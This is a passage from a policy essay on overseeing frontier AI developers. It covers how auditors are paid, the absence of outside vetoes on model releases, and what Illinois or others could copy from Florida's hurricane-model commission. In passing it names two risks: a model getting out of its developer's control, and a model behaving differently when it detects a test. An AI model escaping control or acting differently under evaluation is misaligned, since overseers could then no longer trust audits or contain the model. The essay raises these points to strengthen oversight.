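How auditors are paid may matter even more. The best evidence comes from Gujarat, India, where factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran a two-year experiment with the state's regulator on 473 factories. In the treatment group, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other people recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that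 a factory met the legal limit, and the factories then cut their pollution. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it can't isolate the effect of payment.

Illinois could do the same by charging each large developer a levy and assigning its auditor. The levy would be trivial for these companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors, and METR has long avoided taking money from developers for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to models. Donations can support a few dozen researchers, but probably not compulsory annual audits of every large developer.

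An annual audit also can't block a release, because most releases will happen between audits. Today only the developer can stop a model from being released. The European Commission has the closest thing to an outside veto. Since August 2026 it has been able to require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. But that power applies after the model is on the market, when copies of an openly released model could no longer be recalled.

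### Florida's commission, seat by seat

Suppose that a state or Congress wanted a commission like Florida's for frontier models. Most of the seats have an obvious counterpart.

| Florida seat | Counterpart for a frontier model | A question for that member |
|---|---|---|
| Meteorologist | Microbiologist, security researcher or clinician, depending on the harm | How much would the model add to the danger? |
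| Structural engineer | Engineer who runs a power grid or hospital systems | What would break, and how fast could people repair it? |
| Statistician | Statistician | Do the tests support the claimed failure rate? |
| Computer systems professor | Security engineer | Could someone steal the model, or could it get out? |
| Three actuaries and an insurance finance professor | Actuaries and an economist | Could the developer pay for the damage? |
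| Consumer advocate | Advocate for users and for people who never chose to use it | Who carries the risk without the benefit? |
| Emergency management director | The same, or a public health official | Could the emergency services cope? |
| Heads of the hurricane fund and the state insurer | Officials who would have to pay for uninsured losses | How much could taxpayers owe? |

The first row is the most difficult. Wind is a single hazard studied by one science, but reviewing a frontier model would require an expert on each of several unrelated dangers. The commission would probably need panels or a larger team of inspectors.

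Nobody in the table knows how to train a frontier model. Florida reserves no seat on its commission for people who build hurricane models, and relies on its inspecting team for technical knowledge. This is a good arrangement to copy. Former employees of AI companies could inspect code and training records but not vote, which would reduce concern about their loyalty to old employers and any shares they still hold.

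The analogy fails because a frontier model's outputs are harder to check than a hurricane model's. A hurricane model estimates the loss in dollars for a given building in a given place, so inspectors can recognise a wrong answer. They can check that a stronger house has a lower expected loss than a weak one and that losses generally decrease with distance from the coast. A frontier model can write software, give medical advice and control other programs, and no list could cover all its outputs. It may also behave differently when it detects a test, a problem that doesn't arise with hurricane models.

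Florida also has the advantage of data from past storms. Companies must show that their models reproduce the losses from known hurricanes, and insurers have paid hundreds of thousands of claims that can be used to check the models. The AI disasters that people fear most have no past losses to check against, which is also why insurers struggle to price them. More data exists on everyday harms, and a commission that approved a model for one narrow job, such as renewing prescriptions, could use real outcomes much as Florida uses claims.

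Florida's review is also slow. The commission adopted its current standards in October 2025, and the first models to meet them should be approved between May and July 2027, about 20 months later. That approval lasts until November 2029. Developers replace frontier models within months, so a review at Florida's pace would mostly certify outdated models.

Finally, the state can enforce the commission's decisions because the houses are in Florida, and an insurer that wants to cover them has to file its rates there and use an approved model. An AI developer, by contrast, can train a model in one state and serve customers everywhere. But Florida only bans insurers from using unapproved hurricane models for one purpose, and a state could similarly forbid its hospitals, water utilities and public agencies from using an uncertified AI model. Such a rule would give developers a reason to submit to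 inspection, but it wouldn't stop them from releasing an uncertified model to everyone else or using a dangerous one internally.

Florida's rule about differences could apply even to an audit without a veto. Illinois could require developers to tell the auditor whenever the model customers are using differs from the one the auditor examined, and to show how much its scores on the agreed safety tests have changed. Florida's 1% threshold wouldn't suit every test, but the developer and the auditor could agree on a threshold for each one before the first audit.
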